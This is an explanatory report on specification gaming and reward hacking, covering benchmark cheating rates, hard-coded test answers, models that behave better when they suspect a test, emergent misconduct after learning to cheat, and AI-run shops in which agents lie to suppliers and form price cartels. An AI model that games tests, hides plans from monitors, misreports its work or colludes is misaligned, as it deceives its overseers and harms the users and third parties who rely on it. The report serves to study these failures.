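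The researchers then named the specific exploit in each setting and told the models not to use it. This reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started from a low rate, and it nearly eliminated invalid sales. It worked less well on coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong. The instructions may have worked better than METR's because they were more specific, although the models and tasks also differed. A company can't forbid a loophole it hasn't thought of, so the benefit in real use would probably be smaller. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) introduces a benchmark to study this, with planted loopholes that software can detect automatically and prompts that vary in how much they reveal about them.

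The researchers also reduced made-up answers by telling models to skip any task they couldn't solve. The rate for the empty file fell below 3% for every model except Grok, which was at 7%. The effect on the coding problems was again weaker.

Composer's scoring scheme suggests why the score for giving up has to be set carefully. A broken call is useless, so scoring it −1 makes sense, but the agent still has an incentive to attempt tasks it has almost no chance of completing. A plain statement that it can't do the task is more useful to the user. If that statement scored −0.5, the agent would do best to give up when its chance of success was below one quarter and to try otherwise. The designer would then have to watch for an agent that gives up too readily, as Cursor had to watch for one that asked questions too readily.

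The May 2026 study also tested whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to game. It compared four pairs of open-weight models, before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. On average, it rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and roughly quadrupled in the coding ones. Part of the increase may reflect competence, since some of the models without this training struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The models are now old, but the comparison is still informative because the two models in each pair are otherwise similar.

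### Tests the agent can't see

Programmers often can't read all the code an agent writes, so they judge it by whether it passes their tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading this can be. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a tool for reading data files to an entire operating system. Each task had a written specification, a set of tests the agent could run without limit, and a second set that stayed hidden from the agent.

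The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests used the same features together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests checked separately that the program could join two tables, group the rows and filter the result. A hidden test combined all three in one query. The written specification required such combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

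Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points. Larger programs had larger gaps. Among tasks with a reference solution of under 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100, meaning that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in several cases the largest gaps widened.

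In one clear case of gaming, an agent was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up the known test inputs and returned stored answers, which would have been useless on any other input.

Much of the rest could be ordinary failure. An agent that builds three features separately but can't make them work together may just lack skill. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill caused many of them. The gap is therefore a better measure of how far to distrust a passing test than of cheating. Whatever the cause, a company buying the software needs to know how far to distrust the tests, and it can find out cheaply by keeping some of them hidden.

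Researchers disagree about whether better models cheat more. Rogero's review cites two other studies that found more reward hacking in more capable models, each with one model family as an exception. Greater skill reduces accidental failures but makes difficult exploits possible, so the answer depends partly on which of these a benchmark mostly counts.

### Rates in late 2026

The AI security company Gray Swan launched the newest broad comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

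| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The agent's goal specified free space but omitted the other team's work.

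All of these are capable commercial models, so the spread in their scores suggests that developers can do a good deal to reduce the problem. Small differences mean less, because Gray Swan averages over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, but a company whose work resembled that scenario would see much more cheating than the score suggests.

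Other tests of recent models gave far higher figures. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at some tasks in an early version of one METR test. In June 2026 Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard coding benchmark, and judged that in 63% of the successes the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The models in the table are newer, but their tasks were also different, so Opus 5.5's lower figure of 4.1% doesn't measure improvement.

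A low cheating rate in tests may also not carry over to ordinary use. A post in November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told that it was being tested. If that result holds up, benchmark rates are too low for any model that can recognise a benchmark. For example, if a model recognised half of its tests and cheated in 2% of those but 10% of the rest, the benchmark would report 6%, while the rate would be 10% for users the model never mistook for testers. The May 2026 study found that models very rarely mentioned being in a test, but noted that a model may recognise a test without writing that down. It also cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave.

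Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The answers METR got from o3 in 2025 were unusually frank.

Gray Swan's ranking is therefore reasonable evidence about which models cheat more on tasks like its own. Transluce's approach of reading ordinary sessions is better for estimating rates in real work, because the agents in those sessions were not being tested. Neither gives a rate that applies to every company's code.

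### From cheating to other misconduct

The harm in these cases is mostly modest, such as an unfinished task, a false report, or a program that works only on its tests. But in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to a test. Learning to cheat might also change how a model behaves on other tasks.

Anthropic found in 2025 that learning to cheat on coding tasks can lead a model to other kinds of misconduct. Its researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning in coding environments that it could exploit. They first gave it artificial documents that made it better at finding the exploits, but the documents alone did not make it behave worse. Once the model was cheating successfully in more than 2% of attempts, its behaviour deteriorated on all six of the researchers' tests for other misconduct. In a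 comparison run in the same environments, where a penalty discouraged cheating, the model's behaviour did not deteriorate in this way.

The other misconduct included deception, disrupting monitoring and sabotaging safety research, according to Rogero. Further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting to it would have concluded that the training had worked. InternetUA reports that another Anthropic study, in August 2026, also found that models which learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

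This resembles the goblins in ChatGPT, which spread to answers that the reward had never covered, but the consequences are worse. Small hacks don't necessarily all have this effect. There is no sign that Composer's broken tool calls led to anything else, and Anthropic deliberately studied a model that cheated a lot. But the result strengthens the case for fixing loopholes quickly, since a model could learn something worse from a hack that does users little harm.

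One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the environment is acceptable. The model may still cheat, but it is then following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for breaking them. Rogero describes this as more successful than training on human feedback at preventing the wider misconduct. It also lets developers see where their scoring is weak. Researchers don't fully understand why it works, later work has found gaps in it, and its developers recommend it only as one of several defences.

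Penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating is riskier. It can work, as in Anthropic's comparison run, but METR warns that it also rewards cheating in ways the monitor can't detect. Rogero cites research in which models were trained against a monitor that read their written reasoning. The models learned to hide their plans and kept cheating. METR prefers to use the monitor to find the exploit and then fix the scoring. Cursor did something similar when it stopped discarding broken tool calls, which removed the reason to make them.

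## Profit as the target: pricing software and AI-run shops

Telling software to maximise profit can have unintended results, although profit seems a safer target than clicks or test scores because companies usually do want more money. One seller's profit depends on how other sellers respond, so pricing programs that react to each other can produce results that neither owner planned. An AI agent that runs a shop can also raise its bank balance by cheating suppliers, customers or rivals, and its owner may or may not mind.

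### The $23 million textbook

In 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, according to Eisen's account in Neatorama's *The $24 Million Book on Amazon* (2011).

The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, both used software to set their prices. As Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* recounts, profnath's program set its price once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, which made it slightly cheaper. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen's guess, reported in Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, was that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a margin to buy a copy elsewhere. Each rule makes sense if the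 other seller's price stays put. Together, they multiplied both prices every day by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

a rise of about 27%. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million in 52 days. The price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. Someone at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97.

Prices rise if the two multipliers give more than 1 when multiplied together, and fall if they give less. If bordeebook had also undercut its rival by 0.17%, prices would have halved in about seven months. Neither seller could have found the fault by testing its program against a fixed price, since the fault appears only when the other seller's price reacts. A maximum price would have stopped the spiral, but Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* notes that neither program had a "sanity check".

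The sellers clearly didn't want this result, but the case fails the three-part test for specification gaming because the programs applied fixed multipliers and didn't optimise anything. According to the encyclopaedia entry for *The Making of a Fly*, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, cited the case in 2017 as an early example of tacit collusion by algorithms. It is a poor example, because collusion makes sellers money and this pricing made the book unsellable.

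### How programs can learn to keep prices high

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices high without communicating, because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Take two shops that each earn 10 a day at high prices and 6 a day at competitive ones. A shop that undercuts the other earns 15 until its rival responds. If the rival then charges the competitive price for good, the undercutter has gained 5 once and loses 4 on every later day. Let *δ* be the value today of one unit of profit tomorrow. Undercutting is a mistake if

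4*δ*/(1 − *δ*) > 5,

which is true whenever *δ* is above 5/9. Shops that change prices daily value tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so even two days of retaliation would be enough to deter them.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could learn this for themselves. Their simulated firms set prices at the same time, over and over, using Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. As *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, explains, each program had a small memory of its own and its rivals' past prices. For every remembered situation and every price it could charge, the program stored an estimate of long-run profit. After each round it updated the estimate for the price it had just charged:

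new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit now + *δ* × best estimate for the next situation),

where *α* sets the speed of learning. It usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random.

The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they settled on high prices. With two firms, the average profit gain was 85%, on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other did the same, and both then gradually returned to the high level.

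That retaliation is central to the debate. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain it, and spurious if the programs have failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable. Abada and Lambin argue that the high prices come from poor exploration, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. Calvano and colleagues reply that their programs punished price cuts, and that prices depended on how much weight the programs gave to future profit. This is a good reply, because the threat of future punishment should have less effect on a program that gives future profit less weight.

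Another objection is that the programs needed about a million rounds to settle, which would take 114 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to Q-learning, which is slow by design. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) supports them by showing that a more advanced algorithm can learn to collude much faster in the same environment, although only in some runs.

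A company could also avoid the wait by training its program in a simulation before using it. But the program would then face rivals it hadn't trained with, and the collusion seems to depend heavily on the partner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports that when Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different training runs, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, and further learning only partly restored it. In a similar test by Eschenbaum and colleagues, with learning switched off, prices returned on average to the competitive level. But collusion survived new partners when each program could remember only its own last price.

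There is also little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. The simulations are therefore convincing evidence that software can sustain high prices without an agreement, but they don't show that it often does.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines how the software affected margins. The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from structural breaks (sudden, lasting changes in how a station sets its prices). Most of the breaks came at about the time the software arrived, which supports treating them as signs of adoption.

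Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager whose margins are falling might be keener to try it. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, which is something that makes a station more likely to adopt the software but shouldn't otherwise affect its margin.

In the 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the pricing software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if one adopted the software and rose by 28% if both did. If the usual margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about €1.12 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

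This pattern is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, because stations without competitors should then have gained too. The evidence is weaker because the researchers inferred adoption from breaks in the data, which could have other causes. The instrument also fails if headquarters changed another policy at the same time. The timing of the breaks makes other causes less likely, but doesn't rule out a simultaneous policy change.

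It is also unclear whether the programs learned to collude. Harrington (2024) points out that the widely adopted software came from an outside developer, a2i Systems. If two rival stations both bought it, its design could have raised margins without either station's program learning to retaliate. This is a good reason to distinguish high algorithmic prices from collusion, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) recommends. Drivers pay more in either case, but a regulator would need a different remedy for each.

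### Where the law stands

Competition law in the United States and the European Union handles shared pricing software better than programs that learn independently. The Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaties both target coordination between companies. If rivals knowingly coordinate through a common program, the software is no defence. These laws are much harder to apply when two programs separately learn to retaliate, because there may be no agreement between the companies.

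The main American cases concern RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software. Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022 and early 2023, alleging that the software let the landlords collude to raise rents. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements don't decide whether programs can collude unlawfully on their own, because the renters alleged that landlords had colluded through a shared supplier.

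RealPage has settled with the federal government, but other cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states that want to pursue their own. In Washington, DC, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in the city's lawsuit.

New York has gone further and banned residential landlords from using technology that lets them fix rents. RealPage challenged the law and won a preliminary injunction, which the state's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, object that fragmented, vague legislation leaves companies unsure what they may do. That is a fair objection to a ban on "technology", but a weaker reason to leave independent learning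 outside the law altogether.

### Project Vend

A pricing program only sets prices, while an AI agent running a shop also chooses stock, negotiates with suppliers and answers customers. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, sold real goods to staff, and its job was to make a profit.

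Claudius lost money, mostly by being too obliging. Anthropic staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, and it offered them 25% off although they made up nearly all its customers. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

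The agent did badly on the metric it had been given, which is almost the opposite of specification gaming. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, this earlier training often outweighed the instruction to make a profit.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop used newer models and did better. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop rarely had a losing week. These procedures seem to have helped more than a second agent, Seymour Cash, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive to impose discipline.

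Under Cash, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both lost the full sale price. On a $10 item, replacing a 20% discount with a full refund raises the lost revenue from $2 to $10. A manager who tracked only the number of discounts would have considered Cash a great success. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash.

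Claudius also remained easy to mislead. It and Cash were ready to agree to a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price without checking whether it was legal. They dropped the plan when an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says the company had seven real machines by that month, with total sales of over $14,000. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), co-founder Lukas Petersson said of the Anthropic machine that he didn't think humans could do much better. His company sells this kind of automation, so an independent comparison would be more persuasive.

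### Lies and cartels in Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which the pressure to make money is much stronger. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine to run for one simulated year. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and handles complaints. The agent is told that it will be judged "solely" on its final bank balance. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

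The table shows results for six models released in 2026. The balances are averages from solo runs, while collusion was possible only in the Arena.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games and invented rival quotes |
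| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

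GPT-5.6 Sol's cartel shows why such agreements need a threat to enforce them. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes how Sol persuaded two rivals to charge at least $2.15 a bottle, then charged $2.14 itself. All three paid $1.50 a bottle. If 90 customers a day always choose the cheapest machine, keeping the agreement earns each of the three sellers $19.50 a day, while undercutting by a cent earns $57.60 a day until the others notice. Opus 5 was worse at keeping agreements and broke 11 truces, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, but later moved towards it anyway.

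The objective alone doesn't explain this behaviour. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, and models have behaved differently under the same scoring. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than its predecessors and earned less. Weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 had formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. How developers train a model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the profit target. It is less clear whether honesty reduces profit, since better behaviour came with lower earnings in some Claude models but not in GPT-6 Astra.

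A simulation can't show how often agents would do this to real people, especially if they suspect a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th on the benchmark in November 2026 and spent the simulated year wondering whether it was being tested. It remembered details of the benchmark from a published paper and mistook supplier failures and customer complaints for traps. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Some of its suspicions were correct, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers.

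Andon Labs has since run a test with real money. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece, which ran for 77 hours from 30 November. All 15 lost money. Based on the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the average loss was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude and $256 for Gemini. Astra came first without making a sale, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that it spent just $65 per business on advertising. Claude's businesses made 11 sales. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses over so short a period, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model could build a business.

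### Whose intent counts

When an agent sends a supplier a false quote and the shop earns more, the supplier loses but the owner may be delighted. Under the three-part test, the lie is specification gaming if the people who set the objective would reject the result, as when the owner would have refused to send the quote. If the owner would happily have sent it, the lie is ordinary dishonesty carried out by software.

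Vending-Bench makes it hard to tell what the owner wants. The agent is instructed only to make money, and *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's work, quotes an Arena prompt with the warning that all but the most profitable agents "will be shut down". Although an agent that fixes prices is arguably following such instructions, a human manager would not normally take them as permission to break the law, and most real owners would expect an agent to understand that too.

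Even a selfish owner has reason to object, because a bank balance after one year is only a proxy for what the business is worth. Suppose a cartel adds $3,000 to the balance but carries a 5% chance of a $100,000 penalty. The expected penalty is $5,000, so the owner is worse off on average, even though the balance will be higher in most years. Refusing refunds can also raise the balance at the owner's expense if angry customers stay away after the year ends. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, which helps the balance but might ruin a real shop's reputation.

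The company that trained the model presumably wanted it to be honest with everyone, so a lie that pleases the shop owner can still be a failure from the developer's point of view. The definition in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* covers this case because it counts what either developers or users intended. Neither definition counts what the cheated supplier wanted. That is a limit of the term rather than a judgement about the harm, and it is why competition and consumer law don't depend on whether a seller's software did what the seller intended.

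Learned collusion is a clearer case of software meeting its owner's objective. A company that installs pricing software to raise profits will usually be pleased when profits rise, unless it fears prosecution, even though its customers pay more. Critics who compare corporations themselves to paperclip maximisers raise the broader question of whether profit is a good objective for society to rely on.

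As in other cases, how the owner of an AI-run shop responds to discovering that the agent lied is a better guide to the owner's intent than the original instructions. Intent is harder to judge when the owner never checks. The agent's emails and notes may describe the lies openly, but as long as nobody reads them, the owner can keep the profit and truthfully say they never intended the lies.

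## How the failures are classified

Researchers have built four classifications of specification gaming, each based on a different question a company might have about a failure: where in the design process the mistake arose, why the metric stopped working, how the objective differs from what the company wanted, or which part of the system to repair. One failure can therefore have four correct labels.

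### Where the mistake arose

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents in machine learning into five problems, two of which come from a wrong objective. A negative side effect is damage to something the objective ignores, such as the traffic a route planner sends past people's homes. Reward hacking is maximising the objective through an easy solution that defeats its purpose, as when a coding agent makes broken tool calls to avoid recording a failure.

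The problem of scalable oversight arises when designers know what they want but can't afford to check for it often. For example, a company can't pay doctors to review every medical answer its chat assistant gives, so it relies on users' ratings.

The other two problems are not normally specification gaming, because they can occur even when the objective is right. Unsafe exploration is harm a system causes by trying things out, as when a pricing program tests ten times the usual price on real customers. Distributional shift is a difference between current conditions and those in training, as when a delivery model trained on dry-weather data sets deadlines in a snowstorm.

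Amodei and colleagues also list six sources of reward hacking. The bleach and advertising examples in this table come from their paper, and the rest are illustrations added for this report.

| Source | What goes wrong | Commercial example |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goal | The system can judge its success only through imperfect sensors | A support bot counts a case as solved when the customer stops replying |
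| Complicated system | More parts mean more bugs to exploit | A coding agent finds the expected answers in an unlocked folder |
| Abstract reward | The reward depends on a concept that is hard to define | A reward for playfulness favours goblins |
| Goodhart's law | A correlation fails under strong optimisation | A cleaning robot that earns points for using bleach pours it down the drain |
| Feedback loop | Part of the objective reinforces itself | Software shows popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular |
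| Environmental embedding | The system can alter whatever computes its score | A coding agent rewrites the test it has to pass |

The advertising loop can turn luck into a lasting advantage. Suppose two equally good ads would each average ten clicks a day, but on the first day one happens to get 11 and the other nine. If the system then shows the lucky ad in larger type, and larger type raises clicks by half, that ad will average 15 a day while the other still averages ten, and the company will have what looks like good evidence that the lucky ad is better.

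*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) divides the failures more simply into reward gaming, where a system exploits a mistake in the reward, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Better scoring can in principle fix gaming, but it won't stop an agent from editing its own tests, so the company has to lock the test files.

### Why the metric stopped working

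Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a metric can stop tracking a goal.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors in the score. In the simplest model, the metric *M* is the goal *G* plus random noise. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the expected value of the goal for a given score is

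*M* × variance of *G* / (variance of *G* + variance of the noise).

Suppose a retailer tests hundreds of headlines, and chance affects the results as much as real differences between the headlines do. A winner that scored 10% above average should then turn out to be only about 5% better than average. Every inexact metric overstates the winner's advantage in this way, but the winning headline is still a good choice.

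In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the metric and the goal are related differently than in ordinary conditions. Sometimes the designers have fitted too simple a formula to those ordinary conditions. A battery owner might measure wear on shallow cycles and badly underestimate it when the software starts using deep ones. In other cases the relationship itself changes. A wind gauge may read too low in storms beyond its design limit, so an insurer that relies on it will underestimate the damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

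Causal Goodhart occurs when a metric and a goal are correlated, but changing the metric doesn't change the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. A chat assistant trained on that reward can then pad its answers without improving them. An action can also disturb a relationship that previously held, as when an energy company chooses a site from a wind map and then builds so many turbines that they slow the wind. The crudest form is metric manipulation, in which someone changes the number directly, as when a teacher alters grades.

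In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the metric. Loan applicants do this when they inflate the items a lender's model relies on. Manheim and Garrabrant separate people who already had their own aims from people whose aims the incentive has changed. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. Tokenmaxxing is a modern example because employees had little reason to waste tokens before their colleagues started counting them.

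*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is persuasive for commercial cases. The retailer's headline performed worse than its test score suggested, even though nothing had gamed the test.

The variants can also be hard to tell apart. Gao and colleagues expect causal and regressional problems to look alike in experiments such as theirs. To separate them, a company would have to lengthen some answers deliberately and check whether their quality improved.

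### How the objective differs from the intent

Pan and colleagues sort failures into three types by how the written objective differs from the one the designer wanted. In misweighting, the objective includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance, as when Facebook counted an angry face as five likes. In an ontological error, the objective uses the wrong measure for a concept, such as medical spending for illness. In a scope error, the objective measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, judging an AI-run shop on its bank balance after one year doesn't reward it for keeping customers for the second.

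Researchers tested nine faulty metrics in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game. Larger neural networks lowered the true score for five of them: one of the four misweighted metrics, three of the four with ontological errors and the only one with a scope error. These counts don't show that wrong weights are fairly safe, because the researchers chose the metrics and tested very few of each kind. In the video game, longer training lowered the true score for a misweighted metric that larger networks had not made harmful.

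The scheme has no separate category for omitted attributes, which is a problem because omissions cause so many commercial failures. In the pandemic simulation, the software balanced public health against the economy but ignored political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but might have provoked unrest because the public could not yet see much sign of infection. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological error, but it could equally be misweighting, with political cost given a weight of zero.

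### Whether the software exploited the score or its surroundings

*AI Finds A Way* separates flawed scores from environments with loopholes. ChatGPT exploited a flawed score when it flattered users, because the ratings rewarded flattery. A coding agent that switches off a project's approval rule exploits a loophole in its environment, because it can change a setting it was supposed to leave alone.

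The clearest comparison comes from two experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II. In the first, software earned points for damaging enemies' shields, which grew back over time. Instead of finishing off the enemies, it let their shields recover and attacked them again. This failure came from the score. In the second, the researchers removed such intermediate rewards. The agents left the area in which the researchers' software controlled them, and the game's own competent program took over and fought the battle. The score may have been fine in this case, but the environment allowed the agents to hand the fight to another program.

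The researchers closed that gap by changing how the boundary worked. *AI Finds A Way* notes that if they had instead penalised the agents for crossing it, the case would have counted as a flawed score. The category therefore depends partly on how the fault is fixed. This is convenient for an engineer deciding what to change, but two companies with identical faults could report them under different headings.

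### Ten cases

The sorting in this table is this reference's own, and several entries are debatable. "None" means that no category fits well.

| Case | Where the mistake arose | Goodhart variant | Gap in the objective | What the software exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health spending as a stand-in for illness | Scalable oversight | Regressional | Wrong concept | Score |
| Traffic on back streets | Side effect | None | Wrong concept | Score |
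| Shrinking delivery deadlines | Feedback loop | Adversarial | Wrong concept | Score |
| Battery trading that ignores wear (simulated) | Side effect | Extremal | Wrong scope | Score |
| Facebook's points for emoji reactions | Goodhart's law | Regressional, adversarial | Wrong weights | Score |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Scalable oversight, abstract reward | Extremal, causal | Wrong weights | Score |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Abstract reward | Causal | Wrong concept | Score |
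| Composer's broken tool calls | Complicated system | Causal | Wrong scope | Score or environment |
| Agent that switched off an approval rule | Environmental embedding | Causal | None | Environment |
| Learned price collusion (simulated) | Side effect | None | None | None |

The health algorithm is a regressional failure of a kind Manheim and Garrabrant describe, in which the metric has an additional cause that the designer ignored. Here that cause was access to care, which, unlike random noise, consistently favours the same people.

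GPT-4o's flattery fits several categories. It is an extremal failure because training pushed flattery beyond the range in which ratings had been a reasonable guide to helpfulness, and a causal one because flattery raised ratings without improving the answers. Calling it adversarial seems strained, because that would require treating an assistant that had learned what people approve of as a party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, so the overlap doesn't count against their scheme. But the variants need different remedies. Keeping a new model close to the old one helps with an extremal problem, while a causal problem needs a test on which flattery can't raise the score.

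The label can depend on the fix, as with Composer's broken tool calls. Cursor fixed the problem by scoring those calls as failures, which makes this a flawed score. If Cursor had instead made the editor reject each broken call until the agent wrote a valid one, the same behaviour would look like a loophole in the environment.

Learned collusion barely fits any of the categories, because the owner wanted higher profit and the market allowed the programs to match each other's prices. The harm to customers counts only as a side effect. The labels for routing traffic through back streets also depend on a judgement about intent, because they assume that the route planner's designers cared about residents. If the designers didn't, that row should look much like the one for collusion.

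### What the classifications leave out

Technical labels don't show who is harmed, whether the company knew about the harm or whether it gained, yet these facts largely determine whether anyone fixes the problem. For example, battery wear from trading and back-street traffic from navigation apps are both labelled side effects. The battery's owner pays for the wear, and so has a strong reason to correct the software once the loss becomes clear. The traffic harms residents rather than the navigation company, which may lose users if it protects them.

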